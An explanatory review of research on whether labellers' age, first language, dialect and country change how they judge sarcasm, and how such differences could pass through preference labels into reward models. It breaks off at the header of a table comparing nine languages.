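# Whether labellers' age, first language and country change how sarcasm is judged in the preference data behind reward models

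## How a sarcasm judgement could enter a reward model

A reward model scores an AI system's responses. Developers train it on people's choices between pairs of responses, then use its scores to train a chatbot or to select the best of several answers. The people who make these choices are called labellers, annotators or raters. They consider qualities such as accuracy, length and politeness, but occasionally their choice also depends on whether they read a user's message as sincere or sarcastic. If labellers of different ages, first languages and countries read such messages differently, the difference could affect the scores, and so how a chatbot answers sarcastic users.

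Suppose a user writes, "Great, another update that deletes my files", and a chatbot produces two replies. Reply A is an apology with instructions for recovering deleted files. Reply B takes "great" literally, expresses pleasure that the update is useful, and explains how to choose which files it clears. One labeller sees a complaint and chooses A. Another assumes the software is meant to tidy up old files, takes the praise as sincere, and chooses B. Most fluent readers would probably choose A here, but careful readers could well disagree about a milder message, such as "Nice, the menu has moved again".

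### What counts as sarcasm

Verbal irony is a statement whose intended meaning differs from its literal meaning. Sarcasm is verbal irony that usually criticises or mocks. *The Iron(ic) Melting Pot* (Loakman, Maladry and Lin, 2023) reviews how researchers evaluate machine-written humour, irony and sarcasm. It describes the traditional view that sarcasm is a kind of irony with an aggressive tone and an intention to ridicule. It also distinguishes verbal irony from situational irony, where events defy expectation, as when a fire station burns down.

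Many datasets do not distinguish irony from sarcasm. According to *A Survey in Automatic Irony Processing* (2022), most computational linguists use the two words interchangeably because the boundary is too vague even for people. *Computational Sarcasm Analysis on Social Media* (2022), a review of sarcasm research, also found many works that did not separate them. Loakman and colleagues add that people increasingly call any verbal irony sarcasm. *FarsEval-PKBETS* (2025), a Persian-language test for AI models, groups sarcasm, ridicule, humour, mockery and satire under irony.

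For *iSarcasm*, Oprea and Magdy (2019) asked Twitter users to submit a sarcastic tweet of their own, and a linguist then sorted the 777 tweets that passed quality checks. Only 324 were sarcasm in the narrow sense of contradicting the facts and criticising someone. Another 245 were irony with no obvious criticism of an addressee, and the rest were satire, overstatement, understatement and rhetorical questions. Findings about "sarcasm" in this literature are therefore often about verbal irony in general. Two groups of labellers might agree about open mockery but disagree about a dry understatement.

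A second distinction is between intended and perceived sarcasm. Sarcasm is intended if the writer of the message reports it as sarcastic, and perceived if a reader judges it sarcastic, whatever the writer meant. A reader may miss intended sarcasm or raise a false alarm by labelling a sincere message sarcastic. In the test portion of their dataset, Oprea and Magdy had three labellers judge each tweet and took the majority view. The labellers missed 26 of the 87 tweets that were meant sarcastically. They called 111 tweets sarcastic, 50 of which were sincere. All the labellers had the same gender and country, so differences among them in those traits cannot explain the errors.

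The intended meaning usually matters most for a chatbot, because the person who lost the files is waiting for help. But a labeller can report only the meaning they perceive, unless they wrote the text themselves.

### From a choice to a score

The model under training, or a closely related one, produces two responses to a prompt, which consists of the user's message and any earlier conversation. A labeller then compares the responses. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reproduces an early interface from the AI company Anthropic in which the labeller talks with the model and picks the better of two answers. The labeller wrote the message, so there is little room for misreading it. Elsewhere, writing prompts and comparing responses are separate jobs. Lambert lists whether one person should do both as an open research question. It usually comes up because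 people may favour answers that flatter their own views, but it also matters for sarcasm. A labeller who reads someone else's message, without hearing a tone of voice or knowing the writer, has to guess whether it is sarcastic.

The labeller records the choice, often on a scale from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, which rules out a tie. Developers commonly reduce the answer to a binary signal before training. The resulting preference label records which of two AI responses the labeller judged better, but it need not include a reason. A label in favour of reply B looks the same whether the labeller missed the sarcasm, saw it and disliked the apology, or clicked carelessly. *BA-DPO* (2026), a paper on removing labellers' shared biases from training, makes the general point that preference training cannot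 distinguish between the possible reasons for a labeller's choice.

Companies can limit labellers' discretion beforehand by giving them instructions, which Lambert describes as intricate documents with extensive details and corner cases. A rule such as "treat praise for an obvious fault as a complaint" would settle the example about the deleted files, but it would help less when the fault is not obvious.

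To fit a reward model, developers usually take an existing language model and add a small component that outputs a single number, the score, for a prompt and response together. They then need a rule that connects scores to choices. The standard rule is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that turns a difference between two scores into the probability that one response is preferred. If reply A has score a and reply B has score b, then

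P(A preferred to B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Only the gap between the scores matters, so adding ten to both leaves the probability unchanged.

In an invented example, reply A scores 1.5 and reply B scores 0.5. The gap is 1.0, so the formula gives a probability of about 0.73 that a labeller prefers A. During training, each label produces a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the chosen response. The penalty is 0.31 for a label choosing A and 1.31 for a label choosing B. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average penalty over all the labels. For this pair on its own, the average is lowest when the predicted probability equals the share of labellers who chose A. If 73 in 100 chose A, the best gap is about 1.0. If 50 in 100 did, the best gap is zero, and the apology scores no higher than the cheerful misreading.

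In real training, a reward model is fitted to many pairs, and the same parameters score replies to every prompt. Labellers' choices between replies to one sarcastic message can therefore affect the scores of replies to similar messages. A small but consistent difference in how labellers read sarcasm could matter for this reason, but it would be hard to detect because it would be mixed with everything else that affects the score. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, a teaching deck that accompanies Lambert's textbook, lists helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and taste among the things that a reward model compresses into one number, along with the labeller's psychology and culture.

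Developers can also skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the chatbot itself on the same kind of labels, so a sarcasm judgement could reach the chatbot that way too. If developers have another AI model do the comparing, human labellers' backgrounds could have an effect only through that model's own training. Lambert reports that leading companies still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, but that nobody outside them knows the balance between human and AI labels in the latest models.

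### The argument and what would defeat it

The claim that labellers' backgrounds shape how a reward model treats sarcasm, to the disadvantage of some users, rests on four premises:

1. Labellers of different backgrounds read sarcasm differently.
2. The reading changes which response they prefer.
3. Aggregation does not remove the difference.
4. Labellers differ from users in the relevant traits.

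Premise 1 is false if labellers of different age, first language and country pick out the same messages as sarcastic, apart from the disagreement that any two people from the same group would show. Equal totals would not be enough to refute it, because two groups could each mark a fifth of messages as sarcastic but choose different fifths. The evidence is strongest for this premise, because researchers have collected sarcasm labels along with facts about the labellers. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) draws on two such collections. In MultiPICo, labellers marked replies on Reddit and Twitter as ironic or not, and the English part records the gender, age, ethnicity and nationality of labellers from the UK, the US, Ireland, Australia and India. In the Conversational Sarcasm Corpus, people rated how sarcastic a response was on a scale from 1 to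 6, and the records include their gender, age and ethnicity. *The Effect of Sociocultural Variables on Sarcasm Communication Online* (Oprea and Magdy, 2020) compares the judgements of groups of labellers with the writers' own intentions. In all of these, people judged whether a text was sarcastic or ironic, and did not choose between two AI responses.

That missing step is premise 2, which has the least support. It is false if labellers who disagree about the sarcasm still choose the same response, which could happen often. If the cheerful reply B were replaced with a bare list of recovery steps, both labellers may prefer whichever reply has the better steps. Labellers compare only the two responses on the screen, so their reading of the sarcasm can decide the choice only when the responses suit different readings and nothing else, such as a factual error, outweighs that. The nearest preference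 data are about jokes. *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (2026), an entry in a humour-writing competition, released about 2,500 human choices between pairs and noted that such preferences vary with audience, context and culture. But finding a joke funny is a matter of taste, while choosing the right reply to a complaint depends on understanding it, so variation in joke preferences is weak evidence about replies to complaints.

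Aggregation means combining several labellers' judgements into one label or score, for example by majority vote. Premise 3 fails if the combined labels, or the fitted scores, are the same whichever group supplied the judgements. A vote might make them the same when only a few labellers in each group misread a message. Often, however, there is no vote. *Beyond the Binary* (2024) describes the convention as one labeller giving one binary judgement on each pair, so the judgements are combined only when the reward model is fitted. There are theoretical reasons to doubt that fitting corrects the labels. *BA-DPO* holds that biases which labellers share do not average out, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) holds that pooling many people's comparisons does not recover a neutral human preference. Neither argument concerns sarcasm in particular.

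The last premise is a mismatch between the make-up of the labellers and that of the model's users. It is false if the labellers resemble the users in whichever traits affect how sarcasm is read. Variety among labellers does not guarantee this resemblance. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes a diverse pool, which contains a wide range of relevant differences, from a representative one, which roughly matches the population. A company could hire labellers in thirty countries and still have too few from the country where most of its users live. A mismatch is hardly possible when a chat product shows users two answers and asks which is better, because the labeller is then a user and normally wrote the message too. Lambert notes that whether such choices are used for training or only for evaluation depends on the product. He lists who does paid labelling, and whether that population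 is diverse, among the field's open questions.

If only premise 4 failed, labellers' differences would still affect the scores, but in roughly the same proportions as the differences among users. A minority of users could still get replies that suit the majority's reading. Hiring different labellers would not fix this, because the problem would come from using one score for everybody.

Searches of preprints and the wider web on 6 December 2026 found no study that traces sarcasm from labellers' backgrounds through their preference labels to a trained reward model. Such a study would be hard for outsiders to do with commercial data. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, nobody has released an open model with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. A research team could still do a small study with its own labellers.

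Differences between groups of raters can pass into a trained model, as Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*. They collected 27,375 ratings of AI responses from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, then trained separate models on the ratings of women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black participants. On measures of emotional awareness and toxicity, models trained on the ratings of liberal, White and female participants did better than those trained on the ratings of conservative, Black and male participants, by 5.0, 4.7 and 3.4 percentage points respectively. The researchers used DPO, without a separate reward model, and did not study sarcasm. They also did not train models on contrasting age groups, first languages or countries. Age affected only the ratings of helpfulness,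 which were lower among participants aged 51 to 60 than among younger ones.

In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) compared how seven publicly available reward models scored answers to opinion-survey questions with the answers of 60 demographic groups. The models' scores matched some groups' answers more closely than others, and the ranking of groups was fairly consistent across models (average rank correlation 0.67). Elle did not trace this pattern to the people who labelled the training data, and it could also have come from the language models on which developers built the reward models. Most of her data date from the third quarter of 2024.

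## Whether labellers read sarcasm as its author meant it

When two labellers disagree about whether a message is sarcastic, their labels alone do not show who misread it. A few datasets also record what the author meant, so researchers can test the first premise more closely by checking which group of labellers made more mistakes, and whether its members missed sarcasm or saw it in sincere messages.

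### How often first-language speakers misread

Labellers make many mistakes about sarcasm even in their first language. In *Sarcasm Detection is Way Too Easy!* (2022), Abu Farha, Wilson and colleagues used 1,400 English and 1,400 Arabic texts whose authors had said whether they were being sarcastic. In each language, 200 texts were sarcastic and 1,200 were sincere. Five first-language speakers judged each text, and the researchers took the majority view. Adding up the cells of the paper's charts shows that the majority recognised 161 of the sarcastic English texts but also called 164 sincere ones sarcastic, so about half of the texts they called sarcastic were sincere. In Arabic, they recognised 150 sarcastic texts and called 101 sincere ones sarcastic. The English false-alarm rate, 14% of sincere texts, is close to the 13% that Oprea and Magdy found in iSarcasm.

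Most of the missed English sarcasm depended on information that the labellers lacked. Of the 39 texts they missed, 14 required knowledge of the writer and 13 required knowledge of the world. One tweet expressed happiness that the weather had stayed the same all weekend, which is sarcastic only if the weather was bad.

Authors' own labels can also be wrong. One person complained of losing a Twitter follower after saying they were unwell, and added a remark about loving Twitter. The author labelled this sincere, but Abu Farha and colleagues suspect that was a mistake. Some readings counted as false alarms are therefore probably correct, though this affects every group that judges the same texts.

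### Six groups judging the same tweets

Oprea and Magdy compared groups of labellers in their 2020 experiment on sociocultural variables. They collected 30 responses from women in the UK and 30 from men in the US, all aged 25 to 34. Each response contained one sarcastic and three sincere tweets that the respondent had posted, which gave 240 tweets in total, with 30 sarcastic and 90 sincere from each group. (The paper gives the ratio as 1:4, but the design makes it 1:3.) Respondents had to explain the sarcasm and reword the tweet sincerely, and a linguist removed entries that were obviously noise. In one sarcastic tweet, a scientist who had spent over an hour choosing a font for a poster congratulated herself on her valuable contribution to science.

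Six groups of labellers then judged the tweets. For the UK women's tweets, the matched group was other UK women aged 25 to 34. Four groups were meant to differ from the tweets' authors in a single trait: UK women over 45, UK men, US women, and women who were fluent in English but had a different first language. The last group, US men over 45, differed in age, gender and country. The US men's tweets went to a corresponding set of groups. The description gives no country for the groups with a different first language, so their members may also have lived in a different country from the authors.

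Each group supplied three labels per tweet. For each author group, this gives 90 labels on sarcastic tweets and 270 on sincere ones. Oprea and Magdy report precision, the share of "sarcastic" labels that matched the author's intention, and recall, the share of labels on sarcastic tweets that correctly said "sarcastic". They do not print the counts, but these follow from the two measures:

caught = 90 × recall

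false alarms = caught ÷ precision − caught

The matched UK women had a recall of 0.633, which means they caught 57 of the sarcastic items. Dividing 57 by their precision of 0.648 gives 88 "sarcastic" labels in all, of which 31 were false alarms. All the published figures convert to whole numbers within rounding, which suggests that this reading of the design is right. The last two columns below are derived this way. Labellers are aged 25 to 34 unless the table says otherwise.

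| Tweets by | Labellers (text only) | Precision | Recall | Caught, of 90 (derived) | False alarms, of 270 (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK women | UK women (matched) | 0.648 | 0.633 | 57 | 31 |
| UK women | UK women over 45 | 0.483 | 0.633 | 57 | 61 |
| UK women | UK men | 0.610 | 0.678 | 61 | 39 |
| UK women | US women | 0.582 | 0.633 | 57 | 41 |
| UK women | Women, other first language | 0.491 | 0.622 | 56 | 58 |
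| UK women | US men over 45 | 0.455 | 0.622 | 56 | 67 |
| US men | US men (matched) | 0.460 | 0.511 | 46 | 54 |
| US men | US men over 45 | 0.477 | 0.578 | 52 | 57 |
| US men | US women | 0.483 | 0.633 | 57 | 61 |
| US men | UK men | 0.422 | 0.544 | 49 | 67 |
| US men | Men, other first language | 0.355 | 0.544 | 49 | 89 |
| US men | UK women over 45 | 0.356 | 0.467 | 42 | 76 |

On the UK women's tweets, older UK women caught exactly as much sarcasm as the matched group but raised about twice as many false alarms, so their precision was significantly lower (p = 0.0005). Women with another first language missed only one more sarcastic label than the matched group but raised 58 false alarms against 31 (p = 0.0003 for precision). The first-language difference was similar on the US men's tweets, with 89 false alarms against 54 (p = 0.01) and slightly more sarcasm caught.

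People further from the author saw sarcasm where none was intended, but mostly did not miss more of the sarcasm that was there. A chatbot making the corresponding mistake would take sincere praise as a complaint, the reverse of taking the complaint about deleted files as praise.

### A lower threshold or a weaker ability to tell

Labellers may raise more false alarms because they need less evidence to call a message sarcastic, or because they are less able to tell sarcastic messages from sincere ones. Needing less evidence would, on its own, also lead a group to catch more sarcasm. The older UK women raised 30 more false alarms but caught no more sarcasm, so needing less evidence cannot be the whole explanation. Weaker ability alone does not fit well either, because the older women also used the "sarcastic" label more often, 118 times against 88.

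Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing yes-or-no judgements, gives each part its own number. It assumes that every message makes some impression of sarcasm on the labeller, who says "sarcastic" when the impression passes a threshold. If H is the share of sarcastic labels caught, F is the share of sincere labels that were false alarms, and z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, then

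ability to tell apart: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

threshold: c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

A higher d′ means better separation, and a lower c means greater readiness to say "sarcastic". Applied to the derived counts, the formulas give:

| Tweets by | Labellers (text only) | d′ (derived) | c (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK women | UK women (matched) | 1.54 | 0.43 |
| UK women | UK women over 45 | 1.09 | 0.21 |
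| UK women | Women, other first language | 1.10 | 0.24 |
| US men | US men (matched) | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| US men | US men over 45 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| US men | Men, other first language | 0.55 | 0.16 |

On this calculation, older UK women and both non-first-language groups had a lower threshold for calling a tweet sarcastic and were also worse at telling sarcastic tweets from non-sarcastic ones. Oprea and Magdy write that older labellers were more predisposed to call tweets sarcastic, which describes only the difference in threshold.

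The numbers are rough because they rest on the assumption that impressions of sarcastic and sincere tweets vary equally, and because they pool people whose thresholds may differ. If thresholds vary more in one group than in another, the pooled figures will make that group look less able to tell sarcasm from sincerity than its members are. Individual thresholds can vary. The three labellers of *Yor-Sarc* (2026), an African-language sarcasm dataset, said afterwards that they had recognised the same signs of sarcasm, yet they labelled 41%, 46% and 31% of the texts sarcastic.

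A pairwise test would avoid much of this difficulty. Abu Farha and colleagues showed labellers a sarcastic text beside its author's sincere rewording and asked which was sarcastic. Because one of the two must be sarcastic, the labeller's threshold for calling a text sarcastic hardly matters. Individual English labellers chose correctly 82% of the time, though the test is easier than judging a single message because the rewording states the meaning plainly. The researchers did not compare groups of labellers. If older or non-first-language labellers did as well as others on such pairs, a difference in threshold would look like the better explanation for their false alarms.

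What a company could do depends on which explanation is right. Written instructions such as "label a message sarcastic only if the literal reading makes no sense" might lead labellers to require stronger evidence before calling a message sarcastic, but they could help less with labellers who cannot tell sarcastic wording from sincere wording.

False alarms also matter more when sarcasm is rare. A quarter of the tweets in the experiment were sarcastic, but Jang and Frassinelli (2024) cite a usual rate of 8 to 12% in *Generalizable Sarcasm Detection Is Just Around The Corner, Of Course!*. Suppose 100 of 1,000 messages are sarcastic and the error rates are the same as on the UK women's tweets. Matched labellers and older UK women would each catch about 63 of the sarcastic messages, but the matched labellers would mistake about 103 sincere messages for sarcasm and the older women about 203. About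 three quarters of the messages the older women labelled sarcastic would be sincere.

### How firm the differences are

The age effect appears for only one of the two author groups. When US men over 45 judged the younger US men's tweets, they wrongly labelled tweets sarcastic 57 times, compared with 54 for the matched group, and correctly did so six more times than that group. Neither difference was significant. (One passage of the paper calls this group older UK women, but the tables and the discussion of the result refer to older US men.) Oprea and Magdy suggest that labellers over 45 are more inclined to see sarcasm whatever their gender and country, but they base this on groups that differed from the tweets' authors in several traits at once, and the older US men's results on US men's tweets do not support it.

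The tweets' authors were also all young, so labellers over 45 were always judging someone at least a decade younger. The experiment therefore cannot distinguish a general effect of age from difficulty with another generation's style. If some of the tweets had come from older people, younger labellers might have been the ones with more false alarms.

The number of comparisons is another reason for caution. Oprea and Magdy made 60, comparing five groups with the matched group on precision, recall and the F-score (which combines the two), for two author groups and with and without context. Twelve were significant at the 5% level, when about three would be expected by chance. The measures overlap, so these are not 12 separate findings. A strict correction for 60 tests would require p below about 0.0008. The effects of age and first language on precision for the UK women's tweets would meet that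 threshold, but the first-language effect on the US men's tweets would not. Still, the first-language difference is more convincing than the age difference because it has the same direction for both author groups.

All these results rest on few tweets. Each tweet had three labels, so the older women's 30 extra false alarms could have come from as few as ten sincere tweets.

The abstract lists age, first language and country as significant influences, but the results section reports a significant effect for gender and no significant effect for country. US women caught more of the US men's sarcasm than other US men did (57 against 46, p = 0.034). Two later papers, *The Effect of Arabic Dialect Familiarity on Data Annotation* (Abu Farha and Magdy, 2022) and one by Abu Farha and colleagues, repeat what the abstract says, so readers may see the claim about country without the result that contradicts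 it.

The counts do not rule out an effect of country. US women raised 41 false alarms on UK women's tweets, against 31 for the matched group, and UK men raised 67 on US men's tweets, against 54. Both differences are in the same direction, and an experiment of this size could easily miss a modest effect. Comparing Britain with the United States is also a weak test, since most people in both countries speak English as a first language. Researchers have compared American with Indian labellers, but on texts that the writers had not labelled for sarcasm.

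### What context changed

In the second part of the experiment, labellers received a link to each tweet instead of its text. Oprea and Magdy asked them to look at the surrounding tweets and the author's profile before deciding. The survey took about seven minutes longer on average, so the labellers probably did look.

| Tweets by | Labellers (with context) | Precision | Recall | Caught, of 90 (derived) | False alarms, of 270 (derived) |
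|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK women | UK women (matched) | 0.575 | 0.722 | 65 | 48 |
| UK women | UK women over 45 | 0.471 | 0.633 | 57 | 64 |
| UK women | UK men | 0.583 | 0.622 | 56 | 40 |
| UK women | US women | 0.606 | 0.700 | 63 | 41 |
| UK women | Women, other first language | 0.500 | 0.722 | 65 | 65 |
| UK women | US men over 45 | 0.504 | 0.744 | 67 | 66 |
| US men | US men (matched) | 0.431 | 0.589 | 53 | 70 |
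| US men | US men over 45 | 0.403 | 0.578 | 52 | 77 |
| US men | US women | 0.483 | 0.644 | 58 | 62 |
| US men | UK men | 0.451 | 0.567 | 51 | 62 |
| US men | Men, other first language | 0.408 | 0.667 | 60 | 87 |
| US men | UK women over 45 | 0.406 | 0.644 | 58 | 85 |

With context, the first-language difference was no longer significant for either author group. The age difference on the UK women's tweets remained (precision 0.471 against 0.575, p = 0.005). No group differed significantly from the matched group on the US men's tweets.

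Non-first-language labellers raised about as many false alarms with context as without it, going from 58 to 65 on the UK women's tweets and from 89 to 87 on the US men's. The matched groups' false alarms rose from 31 to 48 and from 54 to 70. Perhaps asking people to search a profile for clues makes them expect to find sarcasm.

Context helped non-first-language labellers catch more sarcasm. On the US men's tweets, their derived d′ rose from 0.55 to 0.89, while the matched group's stayed at 0.87. On the UK women's tweets, it rose from 1.10 to 1.29, still below the matched group's 1.51. Older UK women gained nothing from context by this measure (1.09 without context, 1.06 with it).

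Losing statistical significance is weak evidence that a difference has disappeared. On the UK women's tweets, older US men's precision of 0.504 differed significantly from the matched group's (p = 0.04), but the precision of 0.500 among women whose first language was not English did not. Oprea and Magdy also report no test of whether the gap shrank between the two settings.

Labellers comparing chatbot replies may see earlier turns of the conversation but would not normally see the user's past posts, so the text-only results are probably the better guide to their work, at least for single messages.

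### Dialects within one first language

People who share a first language can speak very different dialects of it. Spoken Arabic dialects differ in vocabulary and grammar, sometimes so much that a sentence in one is incomprehensible to speakers of another. Abu Farha and Magdy collected five labels for each of 1,400 Arabic sentences whose writers had stated the dialect and whether they were being sarcastic. All 22 labellers were first-language speakers of Arabic. Eleven grew up with Egyptian, six with Levantine, four with Maghrebi (North African) and one with Gulf Arabic. The table gives their F-scores for detecting sarcasm, where 1 would be perfect.

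| Labellers' own dialect | Egyptian texts | Levantine texts | Gulf texts | Maghrebi texts | Modern Standard Arabic texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.19 |
| Levantine | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.31 |
| Gulf | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Maghrebi | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.74 | 0.31 |

Abu Farha and Magdy conclude that labellers tend to do better on their own dialect, and recommend recruiting speakers of that dialect. The table only partly supports this. Comparing different labellers on the same dialect's texts (down a column) is safer than comparing scores across dialects (along a row), because an F-score depends on how common sarcasm is, and 131 of the 520 Egyptian sentences were sarcastic but only 16 of the 482 in Modern Standard Arabic. Levantine speakers did better on Egyptian texts than Egyptians did, and Egyptians did slightly better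 on Levantine texts than Levantine speakers did. Labellers were at a clear disadvantage only in particular pairings, such as Egyptian and Maghrebi speakers reading Gulf texts, or Egyptian speakers reading Maghrebi ones.

Familiarity may explain some of this, since 21 of the 22 labellers said they knew Egyptian Arabic. But Egyptian speakers mistook more than half of the texts in every other variety for Egyptian. Maghrebi speakers who said they did not know Levantine also scored higher on it (0.41) than those who said they did (0.29), although the second figure comes from only 30 labels. A company that asks labellers which dialects they know might therefore not learn which ones they can read sarcasm in.

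The study is too small to measure the effect of any one dialect. It had only one Gulf speaker, and its Gulf texts include only ten sarcastic sentences. The paper also gives F-scores without precision and recall, so readers can't tell whether the lower-scoring groups missed sarcasm or labelled sincere sentences as sarcastic.

### Writers and observers

Some misreadings have little to do with anyone's dialect or age. The Conversational Sarcasm Corpus, which Jang and Frassinelli released with their 2024 paper, contains replies by 188 first-language English speakers to described situations, usually involving a friend or colleague. The writers were not told to be sarcastic, and they rated the sarcasm of their own replies from 1 to 6 only after they had finished writing. Another 872 people then rated the replies as outside observers. If ratings above the midpoint count as sarcastic, 2,210 replies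 were sarcastic by the writers' ratings and 2,398 by the observers'.

Although these totals are similar, writers and observers sometimes gave opposite ratings. In one situation, Steve keeps mentioning how people eat in Japan, and the writer replies, "That's cool to hear!" The writer rated this reply 1 for sarcasm, but an observer rated it 6. In another, Steve asks about plans for a date, and the writer replies that they involve Malaysian food and a gig. The writer rated that reply 6, and the observer rated it 1.

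Jang and Frassinelli (2025), in *The Difficult Case of Intended and Perceived Sarcasm*, analysed 7,036 of the replies, each rated by four to six observers, to find out when observers agree with the writer about sarcasm. Writers and observers had also rated how annoyed the writer felt. They agreed more about sarcasm when the writer's annoyance and sarcasm were both high or both low (coefficient 0.15). In those cases, observers who judged the annoyance correctly were also closer to the writer on sarcasm (interaction coefficient 0.42). Judging the annoyance correctly did not help when the writer was sarcastic without being annoyed, or annoyed but sincere.

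Observers therefore seem to infer sarcasm partly from whether the situation would annoy someone. Background could matter here, because people who disagree about whether, for example, a friend cancelling plans for the third time is annoying might also disagree about whether the reply is sarcastic. Jang and Frassinelli did not test this.

*Intended and Perceived Sarcasm Between Close Friends* (Jang, Braun and Frassinelli, 2023) reports an earlier experiment with 60 of the writers and 360 of the observers. Observers linked sarcasm more strongly than writers did to two intentions, softening criticism and saying something clever. Writers who used more sarcasm in daily life rated their own replies as slightly less sarcastic, which the researchers tentatively attribute to a higher threshold. If so, even an author's label depends partly on that author's idea of what counts as sarcasm.

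Neither gender nor education predicted how sarcastic the observers found the replies, though groups with the same average rating can still read individual replies differently. The released corpus records the observers' ages, so a researcher could check whether older observers misread younger writers more often, and whether younger observers do the same with older writers.

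## Whether groups of labellers disagree more than chance would produce

Most sarcasm datasets do not record what the writer meant, so they can show only whether groups of labellers differ from each other. That is enough to test premise 1 if researchers can estimate how much groups would differ by chance. Two randomly chosen groups will disagree about some messages, so a difference between age groups or countries is evidence only if it is larger than the difference between random groups.

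### Indian labellers reading American texts

Joshi, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2016), in *How Do Cultural Differences Impact the Quality of Sarcasm Annotation?*, asked two Indian linguists to label 2,278 American tweets and 5,854 posts from American discussion forums. Other researchers had already collected American labels for both sets. The comparison uses Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for luck:

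κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by luck) / (1 − agreement expected by luck)

A kappa of 0 means that two people agree no more often than luck would produce, and 1 means that they always agree.

| Pair | Tweets: agreement | Tweets: κ | Forum posts: agreement | Forum posts: κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian labeller A and Indian labeller B | 85.8% | 0.69 | 92.6% | 0.70 |
| Indian labeller A and the American labels | 80.1% | 0.52 | 89.8% | 0.57 |
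| Indian labeller B and the American labels | 80.0% | 0.51 | 83.3% | 0.29 |

The Indian labellers agreed with each other more than with the American labels. On the tweets, the American labellers agreed with each other more than the Indian labellers did, with a kappa of 0.81, although the paper's abstract can be read to mean the opposite. There is no kappa for agreement among the American labellers on the forum posts.

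Both Indian labellers used the "sarcastic" label more often than the Americans had. Judging by the published agreement rates, they applied it to about 820 and 750 tweets, compared with 506 for the Americans, and to about 860 and 840 forum posts, compared with 742. The Indian labellers told the researchers they had become suspicious of every sentence. This resembles the extra false alarms that Oprea and Magdy found among labellers with another first language, although here nobody knows which of the extra labels were wrong.

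Some disagreements came from missing knowledge. The labellers did not recognise the footballers in a tweet about West Ham, so they could not tell whether its praise was sincere. They took a tweet celebrating sunshine on a working day as sincere, partly because India's temperatures made them unsure whether a sunny day is pleasant.

The Indian and American labellers differed in more than country. The Indian labellers were both women over 50 with more than 8,000 hours of experience labelling English text, and they worked under the same instructions. The American labels came from different people in earlier projects. Two American linguists of the same age and experience might also have agreed with each other more than with those earlier labels. Labellers A and B also differed from the Americans by very different amounts on the forum posts (0.57 and 0.29), so neither can represent Indian readers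 in general.

Joshi and colleagues also trained simple sarcasm detectors on each set of labels and tested them against the American labels. On the tweets, the detector trained on Indian labels scored 0.77 and the one trained on American labels scored 0.82, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The difference was not significant (p = 0.22).

### EPIC and MultiPICo

Two larger projects recruited labellers from several countries and gave them all the same task. *EPIC* (Frenda, Pedrani and colleagues, 2023) contains 3,000 short exchanges in English, each a post and a reply. Half came from Twitter and half from Reddit, with 600 from each of Australia, Britain, India, Ireland and the United States. The 74 labellers came from the same five countries, 14 from the US and 15 from each of the others. Each labeller judged whether the reply was ironic in 200 exchanges drawn from all five countries,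 which gave nearly five labels per exchange. Labellers disagreed on about two thirds of the exchanges.

*MultiPICo* (Casola, Frenda and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to nine languages, with 18,778 exchanges, 506 labellers and 94,342 labels. Its English part is almost identical to EPIC, so results from one corpus do not independently confirm results from the other. Exchanges again have about five labels on average, but the number ranges from 2 to 21, according to the 2025 overview of *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, a competition that reused the corpus.

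Both projects accepted only first-language speakers of the language they were labelling, so neither corpus can show whether first language affects how people read irony. The selection also affects the comparison between countries. Prolific, the site that supplied the labellers, had no available labellers living in India, so Frenda and colleagues recruited by nationality instead. Indian nationals who live abroad and count English as their first language may read English irony more like British or Australian labellers than most people in India would.

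Both corpora have few older labellers. EPIC had three baby boomers, defined as people aged 58 or over, and MultiPICo had 13, with none in Dutch, Hindi, Italian or Portuguese. So the results by generation mostly compare people from their twenties to their early fifties.

### How the polarisation index works

Casola and colleagues measured group differences with a polarisation index. It is high for an exchange when labellers agree within their own groups but disagree overall. Agreement among any set of labellers is the squared difference between the share who chose "ironic" and the share who chose "not ironic":

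agreement = (share ironic − share not ironic)²

This is 1 if everyone chose the same label and 0 if they split evenly. (The MultiPICo paper prints the formula the other way round, but its own example works only with this version.) The index for one exchange is then

P = average agreement within the groups × (1 − agreement among all labellers)

In an example from the paper, a post curses Zeus for making its author mortal, and the reply curses Zeus too, adding "Every morning." Two women labelled the reply not ironic and two men labelled it ironic. The labels split evenly, so agreement among all four is 0. Both the women and the men agreed completely within their group, so the average agreement within groups is 1. The index multiplies agreement within groups by one minus overall agreement, giving 1 × (1 − 0) = 1, its maximum.

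Dividing the four people into pairs at random would produce a perfect score, and this apparently clear difference between women and men, a third of the time. There are three ways to make the pairs. One puts the women together and the men together, which gives a P of 1. The other two put a woman with a man in both pairs, so agreement within every pair is 0 and P is 0. The average P over the three ways is 1/3.

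If only one of the four labellers had dissented, P would be 0.375 however the pairs were drawn, so such an exchange contains no information about whether gender or any other grouping matters. This is one reason a handful of labels per exchange provides so little information, and the index is useful only as an average over many exchanges.

Casola and colleagues calculated P for each exchange with the real groups, then with random groups of the same sizes. They averaged both over all the exchanges and reported the excess:

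excess = (real P − random P) / random P × 100%

For generation in English, the real average of the index was 0.25 and the random average was 0.21, a difference of only about 0.04. The real average was 16.9% higher, calculated from the unrounded values.

### Age, gender and country in nine languages

| Language | Labellers | Excess for generation | Excess for gender | Excess for nationality | Nationalities compared |
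|---|---|---|---|---|---|
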